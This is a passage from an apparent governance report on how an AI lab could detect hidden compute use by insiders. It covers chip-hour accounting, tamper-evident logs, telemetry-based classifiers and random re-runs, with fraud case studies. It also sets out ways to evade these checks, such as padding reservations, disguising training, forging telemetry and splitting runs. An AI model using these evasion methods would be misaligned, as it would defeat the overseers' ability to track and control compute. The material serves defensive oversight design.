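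Starting a large job wastes time too. *BootSeer* (2025) found that jobs with more than 100 GPUs typically took six to seven minutes to start, and sometimes 15 or more. The lost time adds up when jobs crash and have to restart. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on about 16,000 GPUs, suffered hundreds of unexpected interruptions. If a job of that size restarted 300 times, at six and a half minutes each, it would lose 520,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of what the hidden 90-day run would use. *From Detection to Recovery* also cites an older analysis of Microsoft's clusters that found a median GPU utilisation of about 52%.

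Nearly all of this waste happens inside jobs that the scheduler has recorded, so a crashed or idle job adds nothing to the unexplained total in a chip-by-chip comparison. The remaining discrepancies come from smaller sources, such as clocks that disagree, job records lost in a crash, and maintenance tests that engineers run outside the scheduler. The error in the unexplained total could be well below the 48% or even the 2.82% that one might infer from these studies.

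An executive can still use this waste to hide work under an approved job. If ordinary jobs use half of their chips' capacity, a job that needs only 500 chips can reserve 1,000 without looking strange. Low use would be harder to explain in a large job, since large jobs on SAKURAONE rarely left their chips idle. A lab could require a written explanation when a job of more than a few hundred chips uses much less than it reserved.

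### Leaving too little time for a violation

An investigator can leave some chip-hours unexplained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could show that it had not broken a treaty against large training runs. The operator records what its chips have done. Inspectors confirm as many of the records as they can, for example by repeating small parts of a declared training run on computers they trust. The operator then argues that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

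Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, as assumed earlier, such a run needs about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 216 million available in 90 days. If inspectors confirm how 70% of these were used, the remaining 65 million are too few to complete the run. The inspectors would still have to rule out that the training was split across several clusters.

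To rule out the 1,000-chip run in the same way, a board's investigators would have to confirm more than 99%. Fine-tuning takes even less compute. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips for several months. Much of the diversion that should worry a board is therefore too small for those proposals to cover.

Confirming that a job happened also does not establish how many chip-hours it needed. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating this by dividing the arithmetic that the declared model requires by the speed at which an efficient team could do it:

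chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation here counts only the arithmetic that the model strictly requires. An approved run of 10^26 FLOP needs 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation but only 56 million at 50%. If investigators assume 40% and the engineers achieve 50%, almost 14 million chip-hours are available for something else, more than six times what the hidden run needs. If investigators cautiously assume 50% and an honest team achieves 40%, the team appears to have almost 14 million chip-hours unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues propose assuming the best rate achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it.

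Redundant operations are one reason for the uncertainty. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. By the rule of thumb used earlier, each parameter needs about two operations for a prediction and four more for learning. Repeating the prediction step raises the total from six to eight. An executive could declare that a run repeats this step but skip the repetition, freeing up to a quarter of the declared arithmetic for hidden work. Using all of it would be hard, because the approved run would need more memory without the repetition, and the hidden work would need some too.

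Baker and colleagues list cruder ways of inflating a claim, such as declaring the same job twice or submitting code with calculations that never run. They think the second would be the hardest to counter. All of these tricks hide work under an approved job, so better meters would not expose them.

Scher and Thiergart see fewer difficulties in showing what chips could not have done. One of their proposals is to divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The groups could serve a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model together. A lab that kept its spare chips in such groups would obstruct a hidden training run on 1,000 of them, but would not prevent hidden inference or a small fine-tuning job. Better methods for training over slow links could also weaken the barrier.

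These papers deal mainly with governments that want to check on each other without giving away secrets. A lab's board has an easier task in this respect because the lab owns the code and models. Its investigators can read job records directly, without the special computers that two rival states would have to build and trust. Scher and Thiergart point out that greater access can often make up for missing technology. An executive diverting compute also has fewer resources than a state and needs technicians' help to rewire a power supply.

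In other respects the board is worse off. A foreign inspector has the support of a government, while a lab's investigator may depend on the suspected executive for a salary, a budget and permission to enter the building. The executive can also say that a project is too sensitive for the investigators to see. To prepare for this, the board could appoint at least one investigator who is authorized to see everything.

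### A statistical test from the nuclear industry

Chip-hour records will not balance exactly even when nobody is diverting compute, so investigators need a rule for when to raise the alarm. Plants that process uranium or plutonium have had this problem for decades. They cannot count their material exactly, because some of it sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, and every measurement has an error. Operators periodically measure what they have and compare it with what they should have according to their records. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is the counterpart of unexplained chip-hours.

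Suppose that random errors in a lab's monthly comparison follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and that somebody diverts an amount *D* each month. The lab raises an alarm when the unexplained total exceeds 2σ. The chance of detecting the diversion in a given month is

Φ(*D*/σ − 2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations from its centre. If *D* and σ are both 1% of the cluster's capacity, this is Φ(−1), or 16%. The error that month has to push the total up by at least another 1% to trigger the alarm. With no diversion at all, the chance of a false alarm is 2.3% a month.

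Adding months together makes diversion easier to detect because random errors partly cancel. Over 12 months the diversion grows to 12*D*, while the error grows only to σ times the square root of 12, or about 3.5σ. If *D* equals σ and the alarm is set at twice this larger error, the chance of detection is Φ(3.5 − 2), or 93%. The table gives results for diversions of different sizes when σ is 1%. Its last column adds a constant bias of unknown size.

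| Diversion, as a share of capacity | One month | Three months together | Twelve months together | Twelve months, with a constant bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 13% | 39% | 6% |
| 1% | 16% | 39% | 93% | 15% |
| 2% | 50% | 93% | Almost 100% | 47% |

The hidden 90-day run takes 1% of the cluster, so the lab would have a 39% chance of detecting it. Waiting for the annual total would lower the chance to 13%, because the other nine months would add error but no more diversion. To have a 95% chance within the 90 days, the lab would need to reduce σ to a little under 0.5%.

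The 93% also depends on the errors being independent from month to month. If a meter treats lightly loaded chips as idle, it might miss 1% of the busy chip-hours every month. A diversion of 1% would then bring the unexplained total back to zero on average, and 12 months of zeros add up to zero. When investigators do not know the bias, they have to allow for it. If its likely size has a standard deviation of τ, the chance of detection after *n* months is

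Φ(*nD*/√(*n*σ² + *n*²τ²) − 2).

As *n* grows, the random errors matter less, and the chance approaches Φ(*D*/τ − 2). With τ also at 1%, it cannot exceed 16% for a diversion of 1%, however many years of records the lab has. This is why the last column of the table is so much worse than the one before it.

Investigators can reduce the bias by running a known number of chips for a known time and checking what the meters record. They can also compare three months with the 12 before them, which cancels out any constant bias. The chance of detecting the 90-day run is then 33%, not much worse than the 39% without bias. But this works only if no compute was diverted in the earlier months. Kimpson found the same weakness in the current probe, which could miss hidden training without warning if the operator had also run training while the inspector was recording normal work. At a lab that is growing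 quickly, a new cluster may not have 12 earlier months to compare against.

If a facility allows for a fixed amount of loss, a thief who knows the amount can try to avoid detection by staying within it. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch nuclear research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. He reportedly took it in small amounts over several months and kept the total within the plant's permitted losses. By most accounts the police found him by chance while dealing with an unrelated theft. The theft is well established, but the claim that he stayed within permitted losses seems to rest largely on his own account.

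An executive would probably know how much unexplained chip time the lab tolerates, and might have helped to set the limit. If a lab with 50,000 chips ignored discrepancies below 2% a month, an executive could divert the time of nearly 1,000 chips indefinitely. Investigators should therefore add up discrepancies over time, even when each is within the limit, and any increase in the limit should require the board's approval.

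A diversion is also harder to detect in a larger account. In a fleet of 1.7 million chips, the hidden run takes only 0.06% of capacity, so an error of 1% would hide it. If the lab keeps a separate account for each cluster of 100,000 chips, the run takes up 1% of one account. But with 17 accounts, the lab should expect nearly five false alarms a year. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by measuring a plant's whole inventory again, which is slow and expensive. A lab with good records could respond more cheaply by looking up which machines were in use with no recorded job.

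An executive might try to defeat separate accounts by spreading the work thinly across all of them. That is difficult for training, which needs fast links between chips, but easier for inference, where each agent can run on its own few chips.

Short bursts are harder to detect in monthly accounts. An 88-hour burst lasts about an eighth of a month, so it would have to occupy 16% of a cluster to have a 50% chance of being detected. OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem used perhaps 23,000 chips, based on the earlier estimate from its cost. A monthly comparison would have a 79% chance of detecting a hidden effort of that size on a cluster of 100,000 chips. If a single account covered all 1.7 million chips, the chance would be about 3%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

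A daily comparison would expose a burst of that size almost immediately, unless the executive had booked it under an approved job. The smaller effort in the same project used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours. At the same number of chips per agent, it would have needed about 230 chips, or 0.23% of the cluster, which is too few for any test of the cluster's totals to detect. But somebody checking individual machines might notice 230 chips that had been busy for two days without a job record, so the lab should keep the detailed readings behind its totals.

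## Checking that job records are complete and true

Meters cannot expose a hidden job if its record is false or was altered afterwards. A lab therefore needs to check whether its records were true when they were made and whether anyone has changed them since. Cryptography can reveal changes, but checking whether a record was true requires comparing it with other evidence, such as the chips' behaviour or the result of running the job again.

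### How a log can reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect any later change or deletion. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a fixed formula calculates from data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. A good formula also makes it impractical to find other data with the same hash.

In the simplest design, software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash of the entry before it. The example below has four jobs and uses a formula simple enough to check by hand. The formula multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the job's chip-hours, divides the total by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first job has no previous hash, so the formula uses zero instead.

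| Entry | Job | Chip-hours | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 3 to 5,040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data processing | 400 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning | 24,000 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | "Evaluation" | 504,000 | 46 | 54 |
| 4 | Software test | 900 | 2 | 82 |

Entry 3 is the suspicious "evaluation" from earlier, which held 1,000 accelerators for three weeks. The formula gives 10 × 64 + 504,000 = 504,640, which leaves a remainder of 46. If an administrator later cuts the entry to 5,040 chip-hours, the last fingerprint changes from 2 to 82. If they delete the entry, it changes to 85. Anyone who had noted the original 2 would know that something earlier in the log had changed. This toy formula has only 97 possible fingerprints, so a cheat could easily find a change that leaves the last one at 2. SHA-256, a formula commonly used in practice, has about 10^77 possible fingerprints.

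An administrator who controls the whole log could change entry 3 and recalculate every later fingerprint, and the log would still look consistent. To prevent this, the lab regularly sends the latest fingerprint to outsiders, such as an auditor, who keep copies. If it does so every hour, an administrator has at most an hour to alter an entry unnoticed.

Checking one entry in a long chain means recalculating all the later ones. A tree of hashes is quicker. The software hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, is left. With the same toy formula, the four entries give 12, 41, 85 and 27. The software combines a pair by multiplying the left number by 10, adding the right one and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. The first pair gives 64, the second gives 4, and combining those gives a root of 62.

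To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the lab supplies the entry and two hashes, 27 for its neighbour and 64 for the first pair. The auditor hashes the entry to get 85, combines 85 with 27 to get 4, and combines 64 with 4 to get 62. The auditor then compares 62 with the root already on file. The auditor never sees the other three entries. For a log with a million entries, such a proof would need only 20 hashes. A similar proof can confirm that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

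The outside holders should also compare roots with each other, because an administrator might otherwise keep two versions of the log and show them to different holders. If the software adds a random number to each entry before hashing it, the roots don't reveal the entries' contents, which makes outside custody easier for a lab to accept.

If an executive shortens how long the lab keeps records, the roots can show that old entries are missing but cannot restore them. The lab would need a second copy, held by someone else.

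A tamper-evident log does not ensure that job records are complete or true. A job that bypasses the logging software leaves no entry. If an administrator describes a training run as an evaluation, the log keeps the false description, although the administrator cannot later deny having written it. Complete coverage is difficult even for a leading lab. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

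### What a job record should contain

A project needs to keep records of inference as well as its other jobs. A false record is easier to catch if it contains many details that a reviewer can check against other evidence. An entry that reads "evaluation, 1,000 chips" has too few, because it could describe almost any job.

| Item | Training or fine-tuning | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The person responsible, even if an AI agent submitted the job | The person responsible, and any agent that passed on the task |
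| Approver | Whoever allocated the chips | Whoever granted access to the model |
| Purpose | A project in the board's compute budget | The same, with a description of the task |
| Code version | Hashes of the training code and its settings | Hashes of the model file and its standing instructions |
| Data | Hashes of the training data and the starting model | Prompts and attached documents |
| Chips | Serial numbers, with start and end times | The same, with the number of tokens |
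| Output files | The hash and location of every saved model | Replies, actions taken with tools, and files created |

The hashes of model files are especially useful because they connect jobs. A fine-tuning job starts from one model file and ends with another, so a reviewer can trace any model back through the jobs that produced it. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar rule for treaties, under which any model run at large scale must have a declared training history. If a lab finds a model on its servers that no recorded job produced, either it came from outside or somebody trained it in secret. The lab could also set its inference software to raise an alarm whenever someone loads such a model.

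Storing the text of inference takes little disk space. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens during the Navier–Stokes project. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about half a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. The agents' inputs would take more space because agents reread long documents, but the log can store each document once and refer to it by its hash.

Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to recording prompts than cost is. Prompts contain trade secrets and personal information, and staff might object to a permanent record of everything they ask a model. A lab could encrypt the text, put only its hash in the shared log, and let reviewers decrypt the entries they select.

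The "purpose" field is the easiest to falsify because it describes an intention. It should name a project the board has approved, so that a reviewer can check whether the code and data fit that project.

### The exemption in FTX's software

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried ran it and also controlled one of its customers, the trading firm Alameda Research. Customers could borrow to trade, but if their collateral fell too low, FTX's software automatically sold their holdings to cover the debt. The software exempted Alameda from this rule.

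In a complaint against Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, the SEC (2023) alleged that Bankman-Fried told engineers, including Singh and the chief technology officer, Gary Wang, to write code in August 2019 that let accounts have a negative balance. In May and August 2020 he had them exempt Alameda from the automatic sales, and no other customer had a complete exemption. They also repeatedly raised Alameda's credit limit, until it exceeded $65 billion. The US futures regulator, the CFTC, called one feature of the code an "allow negative flag".

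According to the SEC, Singh first applied the negative-balance feature to accounts that did not trade, to record money owed to FTX, and the code only later became a tool for theft. Similarly, an engineer at an AI lab might exempt an account from logging so that a maintenance test can run, and an executive might use the exemption a year later for something else.

Court records confirm that the people at the top knew about Alameda's exemptions. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeal ruling that upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction, recounts Wang's testimony that he and Bankman-Fried built "special privileges" for Alameda into the code. Bankman-Fried testified that he had not defrauded anyone, but the jury convicted him on all seven counts and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Wang, Singh and Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison, pleaded guilty and testified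 against him. The SEC alleged that Ellison knew of the exemptions and agreed to them.

Cleary (2024), in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*, a review for the bankruptcy court, describes the central fraud as the work of a small group of executives, but others knew some of the facts. Two of the company's lawyers had learned by September 2022 that Alameda was exempt from the automatic sales. One of them, Can Sun, first learned that this exemption let Alameda withdraw customers' money when Singh told him on 7 November, four days before the bankruptcy. Investigators found no evidence that the other lawyer knew that Alameda was spending customers' money.

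Staff at LedgerX, an American subsidiary, found the exemption months before the collapse, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Employees Knew About the Backdoor to Alameda Months Before Collapse* (2023), which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. They were checking whether the main exchange's code could be used in the United States. LedgerX's chief risk officer told her boss, who raised it with Singh, one of the people who wrote the code, but nobody fixed it. LedgerX later fired the risk officer, but the suggestion that her warning contributed comes from unnamed sources.

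Instead, the fraud collapsed after a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet on 2 November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them all and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, more than three years after the first of the special code was written.

A tamper-evident log would have helped with some of FTX's deceptions. The SEC alleged that Singh backdated a series of transfers to make $50 million look like revenue from throughout 2021, then lied to the auditors about them. If outsiders had held each day's root, he could not have inserted entries into earlier days without changing those roots. The log would have been less help with false labels, because it would have preserved them exactly as FTX's staff wrote them. FTX recorded more than $8 billion of Alameda's debt in an account whose name did not mention Alameda, and in 2022 moved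 the debt to the account of a person with no apparent connection to the firm.

Hidden compute use doesn't leave customers demanding missing money, so a lab has to look for such exemptions deliberately. It can start by logging every change to the logging software and its settings. The Block reported that FTX's new managers found the exemption depended on both the code and the customer databases, so a lab should check the settings as well as the code. It could also give its directors a list of every exempt account. Someone who did not write the software could submit harmless test jobs from each type of account, including executives' accounts, and check that they all appear in the log.

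### Telling training from inference

Workload classification can reveal some false descriptions without anyone reading the job's code. It infers what kind of work a chip is doing from measurements such as power and memory use.

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how much each parameter contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, the chips change the parameters. This last step moves a lot of data but requires relatively little arithmetic, so their power use briefly dips. Inference has only the forward pass. When many chips train a model together, they also exchange data in a regular pattern.

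Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report that research on supercomputers has already shown that such measurements can distinguish AI work from other computing when users are not hiding anything. They studied what happens when users do hide something. Their 1,404 runs, on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, included ordinary training, inference, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they took nine standard readings from each chip, such as power, temperature and memory use. They used these readings to train a classifier to decide whether the chip was training a model.

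The classifier was right 98.2% of the time across the whole collection. It mislabeled about 3% of non-training work as training. If that rate held for whole jobs, a lab that ran 10,000 inference jobs a month would have to investigate about 300 false alarms.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Some disguises evaded the first version almost every time, but the classifier always detected a disguise once it had been retrained on examples. It was less reliable on unfamiliar disguises. In the hardest cases, where the person hiding the training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, the detection rate fell to between 43% and 87%.

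They call this last situation a disaster scenario, because a company would have to steal the classifier from its regulator. At a lab, an executive might just ask the security team for a copy. The lower figures are therefore more relevant to a board, unless someone outside the lab keeps and updates the classifier. However, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, because communication between the chips revealed it. These tests used at most eight chips, and none of the multi-chip tests assumed inside knowledge of the classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about a hidden run on 1,000 chips.

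All these figures hold only if nobody can forge the readings. An executive whose staff control the chips' software could make the chips send readings from an innocent job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. The probe took ten million readings a second without relying on the chip's software.

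| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the readings | The chip's own counters | A separate probe on the power cables |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one chip |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Main condition | Nobody can forge the counters | Someone independent installs and guards the probe |

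The extra rule checks for the brief power dip during the optimizer update. It may work less well in practice, because every training recording in the study lasted five seconds and included at least one complete update. A monitor that samples a job at random might miss the update.

Disguises also cut training speed, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At those rates, the hidden 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days on the same 1,000 chips, which would give colleagues and auditors more time to notice it. The tests measured fine-tuning on one chip, so the slowdown for a large run could be quite different.

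*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another way to avoid relying on a chip's own readings, which is to give the chip small test calculations and time them. Other work on the same chip will delay these calculations, so the timings could reveal that a supposedly idle chip is busy, though they would give less information about what it is doing.

A more basic limitation is that classification only catches jobs recorded as the wrong type. It can catch an executive who records a training run as an evaluation, but not one who records it as a different training run, since training is routine at an AI lab. It also can't catch hidden inference that the log lists as ordinary inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, for example,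 a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the results, so much of the training consists of inference.

### Large jobs split into small ones

If a lab reviews only its largest jobs, an executive can avoid review by splitting a hidden run into smaller jobs. The 90-day run on 1,000 chips could appear in the log as 90 one-day jobs of 24,000 chip-hours each. A lab that reviewed only jobs of more than 100,000 chip-hours would review none of them. Banks have a similar problem with criminals who split a large payment into several small ones to stay below a reporting limit.

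In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a way for cloud companies to detect this. The company first checks each job against three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second, and how fast the job's machines exchange data. It classifies a job as training if the job meets all three thresholds, and as potential training if the job meets one or two. It ignores jobs that meet none, unless the customer has declared them as training.

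The company then adds up each customer's flagged jobs over every possible period. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed exceed a limit, the company inspects the customer. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations per training run, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging single jobs at 10^24 operations, so that a customer cannot evade the limit by splitting a run into a few large jobs.

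The paper concludes that the method would work against all but one of the forms of splitting it considers. It argues that dividing a run into consecutive jobs does not change the run's speed or total size, and that adding fake activity can only increase the measurements. This is a logical argument from assumptions about cloud companies, and the paper does not test the method on real jobs. It also notes that the public data for developing job classifiers does not represent frontier training.

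The method would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication. Chips that train one model normally have to exchange data after every step. Seferis and Fist cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that reduced this communication about 500-fold, but with only four groups of eight chips and models of up to a billion parameters. They expect that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave detectable traffic in a frontier run.

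A lab would have to adapt the method, because the hidden run is far below the limit of 10^26 operations. Nearly every research team would exceed a much lower limit, because teams normally run many related jobs. It would make more sense to compare each project's total with the amount the board approved for it.

Adding up jobs by person would also miss a run that an executive had spread across several employees' accounts. A reviewer can connect the jobs more reliably by using the hashes in the job records. Each of the 90 jobs has to load the model that the previous one saved, so the reviewer can follow the files from job to job and find a single run of 2.16 million chip-hours. Somebody could break the link by altering a saved file between two jobs, but the second job would then start from a model that no recorded job had produced.

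### Re-running a random sample

The most direct way to check a record is to repeat part of the job. Labs already save their models regularly during training in case of a crash, so a reviewer could choose ten minutes of a training run, load the model saved at the start, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved model.

Baker and colleagues identify two conditions for such a check. Running the declared job must produce the declared results, and inventing a record that passes must be infeasible without doing the work. The reviewer also has to confirm that each part of a run starts from the model that the previous part ended with. Otherwise someone could join pieces of different runs and present them as one.

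The lab should enter each job in the tamper-evident log before anyone chooses which parts of the job to check. If an executive knew in advance which parts would be checked, staff could prepare accurate records for those parts alone.

As with missing chips, if 1% of the records are false and a re-run exposes every false one, re-running 300 randomly chosen jobs has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If re-runs exposed only half of the false records, the chance would drop to 78%.

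However, one big hidden run might have only one record among 50,000, and a random sample of 300 records would include it less than 1% of the time. The reviewer should instead choose chip-hours at random and check which job was using each one. The hidden run uses about 1% of the cluster's chip-hours, so 300 checks would again have about a 95% chance of finding it. Splitting the run into 90 jobs would not change that chance, because its share of the chip-hours would stay the same.

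If the lab spread the 300 checks evenly over 90 days, it would do three or four a day and have a 50% chance of reaching the hidden run within about three weeks. That is far quicker than the median of 23 months it takes to detect fraud by executives, but it assumes that the lab recognises a false record whenever it checks one.

The cost is modest. If the average job in the sample uses 5,000 chips, repeating ten minutes of it takes about 830 chip-hours, so 300 checks take about 250,000. Starting each job might take another six or seven minutes, bringing the total to around 410,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of what a cluster of 100,000 chips can supply in 90 days. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that is about $800,000, not including the work of reading the code and investigating discrepancies.

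Re-running a job does not always give an identical result. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, a chip might keep only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. A large job may add numbers in a different order each time, and small differences can grow over many steps.

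The reviewer therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept. A stricter limit will catch more false records but also fail more honest jobs. Suppose that 1% of the records are false and that 1% of honest jobs fail the test. Out of 300 checks, the reviewer can expect about three real alarms and three false ones. Doubling the number of checks would double both. A better comparison would help more than a bigger sample, which is the view in the title of *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), a paper on AI work whose outputs vary. The paper describes earlier research, including one project that controls the hardware so that inference gives exactly the same output each time, and another that compares the meaning of an AI agent's actions in the original run and the repeat.

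Training is easier to check in short stretches because small differences between the original run and the repeat have less time to grow. For inference, the lab can record the random numbers used to select the model's words. An agent's work is harder to repeat because websites and other tools may respond differently the next time, so the reviewer would need to supply the responses from the original run.

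Timing a re-run can also expose hidden work inside an approved job. In the earlier example, an executive adds 1,000 chips to an approved run that needs 20,000. If the reviewer repeats ten minutes of the job with all 21,000 chips, the re-run should finish about 5% sooner than the original. That difference is larger than the daily variation in Meta's training speed, so it would stand out if it appeared in several checks.

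Some false records would pass every technical test. If an executive secretly trains a model and records the real code, data and chips but a false purpose, a re-run will still match the record. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies cannot check which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular evaluation, without seeing the code and data. Someone at the lab therefore has to read the code and data and check whether they fit the approved project.

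Reading the records matters even more for hidden inference, because repeating an agent's work would not show who benefits from it. The prompts of an agent drafting a political strategy may make its purpose clear, but an agent summarising opinion polls might look harmless. The reviewer should therefore be able to trace the agent's instructions back to the person who started the work.

Random checks would probably sample a large burst of inference at least once. If 10,000 agents used 23% of the cluster for 88 hours, the lab would make about 12 checks in that time, with a 96% chance that at least one would land on the agents' chip-hours. For the smaller effort described earlier, with nearly 100 agents using about 0.23% of the cluster for 50 hours, the chance would be less than 2%. But reading a transcript takes far fewer resources than repeating a training run, so the lab could check inference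 far more often. With 1,000 random checks a day, the chance of sampling the smaller effort at least once would be about 99%. An AI model would have to do most of that reading, and the lab would need to stop the executive from retraining it or changing its instructions.

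## Separating duties and requiring several approvals

Random checks of a lab's job records can miss a hidden run if the checker works for the executive who ordered it. Accountants guard against this with segregation of duties, dividing a task so that no one person can both carry out an act and hide it. Four duties usually go to different people: authorising the use of an asset, holding it, recording what happens to it, and reconciling those records with other evidence.

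Suppose a manager approves suppliers' invoices, a cashier pays them, a bookkeeper records the payments, and someone else compares the ledger with the bank statement. If the cashier takes $5,000, the bank statement will show a payment that the ledger does not. But if the cashier also keeps the ledger, he can make the two agree by adding a false entry for "repairs". Others will then discover the theft only if somebody asks who approved the repairs.

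### Dividing control over compute

At an AI lab, the asset is chip time. Someone allocates it to projects from the board-approved budget. The infrastructure team has custody of it, because its engineers run the cluster and can start or stop any job. Another team keeps the job records, and a reviewer compares them with the budget and readings from independent meters. An executive who holds any two of these duties gains something that neither duty gives alone.

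| Two duties in the same hands | What the executive can do | What could still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Granting compute and running the cluster | Give chips to a secret project and start the job without asking anyone | A job record that does not fit the budget |
| Granting compute and keeping job records | Approve a job and give it a false purpose that matches the approval | Someone who reads the job's code and data |
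| Granting compute and comparing records | Approve a job and later accept the explanation for it | Engineers or record-keepers who find the job odd |
| Running the cluster and keeping job records | Run a job that has no record | Electricity meters |
| Running the cluster and comparing records | Run an unrecorded job and dismiss the unexplained chip-hours | Anyone else who sees the meter readings |
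| Keeping job records and comparing them | Falsify a record and certify it as accurate | Whoever has to start the job |

Granting compute and keeping the records are probably the most dangerous two duties for one person to hold. That person can give a hidden job a valid approval and a matching record, with chip-hours that agree with the meters. A lab too small to separate all four duties should at least assign these two to different people, and the reviewer should hold none of the other three.

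Executives seldom do this work themselves, but they can control it through the people they manage. If one vice-president sets the pay of both the head of infrastructure and the person who keeps the job records, both have the same reason to agree when the vice-president asks them to leave a job out of the log. A lab can find such weak points by tracing each pair of the four people up the hierarchy to the first manager they share, because that manager can combine their duties. At most companies, all four ultimately report to the chief executive. To prevent the chief executive from combining all four duties, at least one of the four, preferably the reviewer, must answer to somebody else, such as independent directors.

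AI agents make it easy to lose the separation of duties without noticing. If one agent allocates chips, another writes the job records and a third compares the two, an administrator who can change all three agents' instructions holds all three duties, even though the work looks divided.

### The alerts at Société Générale

The French bank Société Générale had separated these duties, but one of its traders still hid bets that reached €49 billion in January 2008. Traders worked in the front office, a separate operations division recorded and checked their trades, and the accounting and risk departments made their own checks. *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inquiry, describes how the trader, Jérôme Kerviel, bet on the direction of share indices and entered fictitious trades that made the bets look balanced. The bank lost €4.9 billion overall.

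The inquiry found 74 alerts, meaning email exchanges in which control staff discussed an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud and 25 indirectly. In July 2007, for example, staff noticed a transaction with a nominal value of €7 billion and a fictitious counterparty. Staff generally followed their procedures by asking Kerviel for an explanation. He gave one, sometimes with a forged email, or cancelled or changed the trade. The procedures did not require staff to verify his answers or inform their superiors, and staff usually did neither.

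The alerts were also scattered, because Kerviel varied his fictitious trades and so dealt less often with the same people. The control departments did not coordinate well enough to see the pattern. At a lab, a reviewer who finds unexplained chip-hours should get the explanation from someone outside the team that used the chips. The lab should also count these incidents for each executive, because a dozen reviewers might each accept one odd answer without seeing the pattern.

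The bank's separation of duties had gaps. Only trading assistants were supposed to make certain accounting adjustments, but the bank's software let traders make them too. When Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, the bank left the post empty for two and a half months. In March, Kerviel himself validated the earnings of his main trading account, and by the end of the month his hidden position had reached €5.5 billion.

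The assistant who handled Kerviel's trades worked for the operations division and did not report to him, yet entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inquiry suspected collusion, but it could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. The separate reporting line did not stop the entries, whether Kerviel recruited or deceived the assistant.

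The bank was investigating its own failure and found that no manager knew of the fraud, a conclusion it had an interest in reaching. The number of ignored alerts is more credible because it embarrasses the bank. The fraud finally came to light when the accounting department checked how much capital the bank needed in case its trading partners failed to pay.

### How a job gets approved

Multi-party authorization is a technical rule that an action runs only after two or more people approve it. Segregation of duties puts different people at different stages of a task, while multi-party authorization puts several people at one stage. For a large training job, it could work like this:

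1. The requester submits the job with its code version, data, number of chips, duration and project number.
2. The software adds the job to the project's other recent use. If the total exceeds a limit, such as 100,000 chip-hours, the job needs approval. Splitting the job into smaller ones would not avoid this.
3. The software picks two approvers at random from a list of qualified people, leaving out anyone in the requester's line of management.
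4. Each approver reads the request on their own device and checks its purpose against the board's budget. Those who agree sign a hash of the whole request with a private key, which produces a signature that others can check but not forge.
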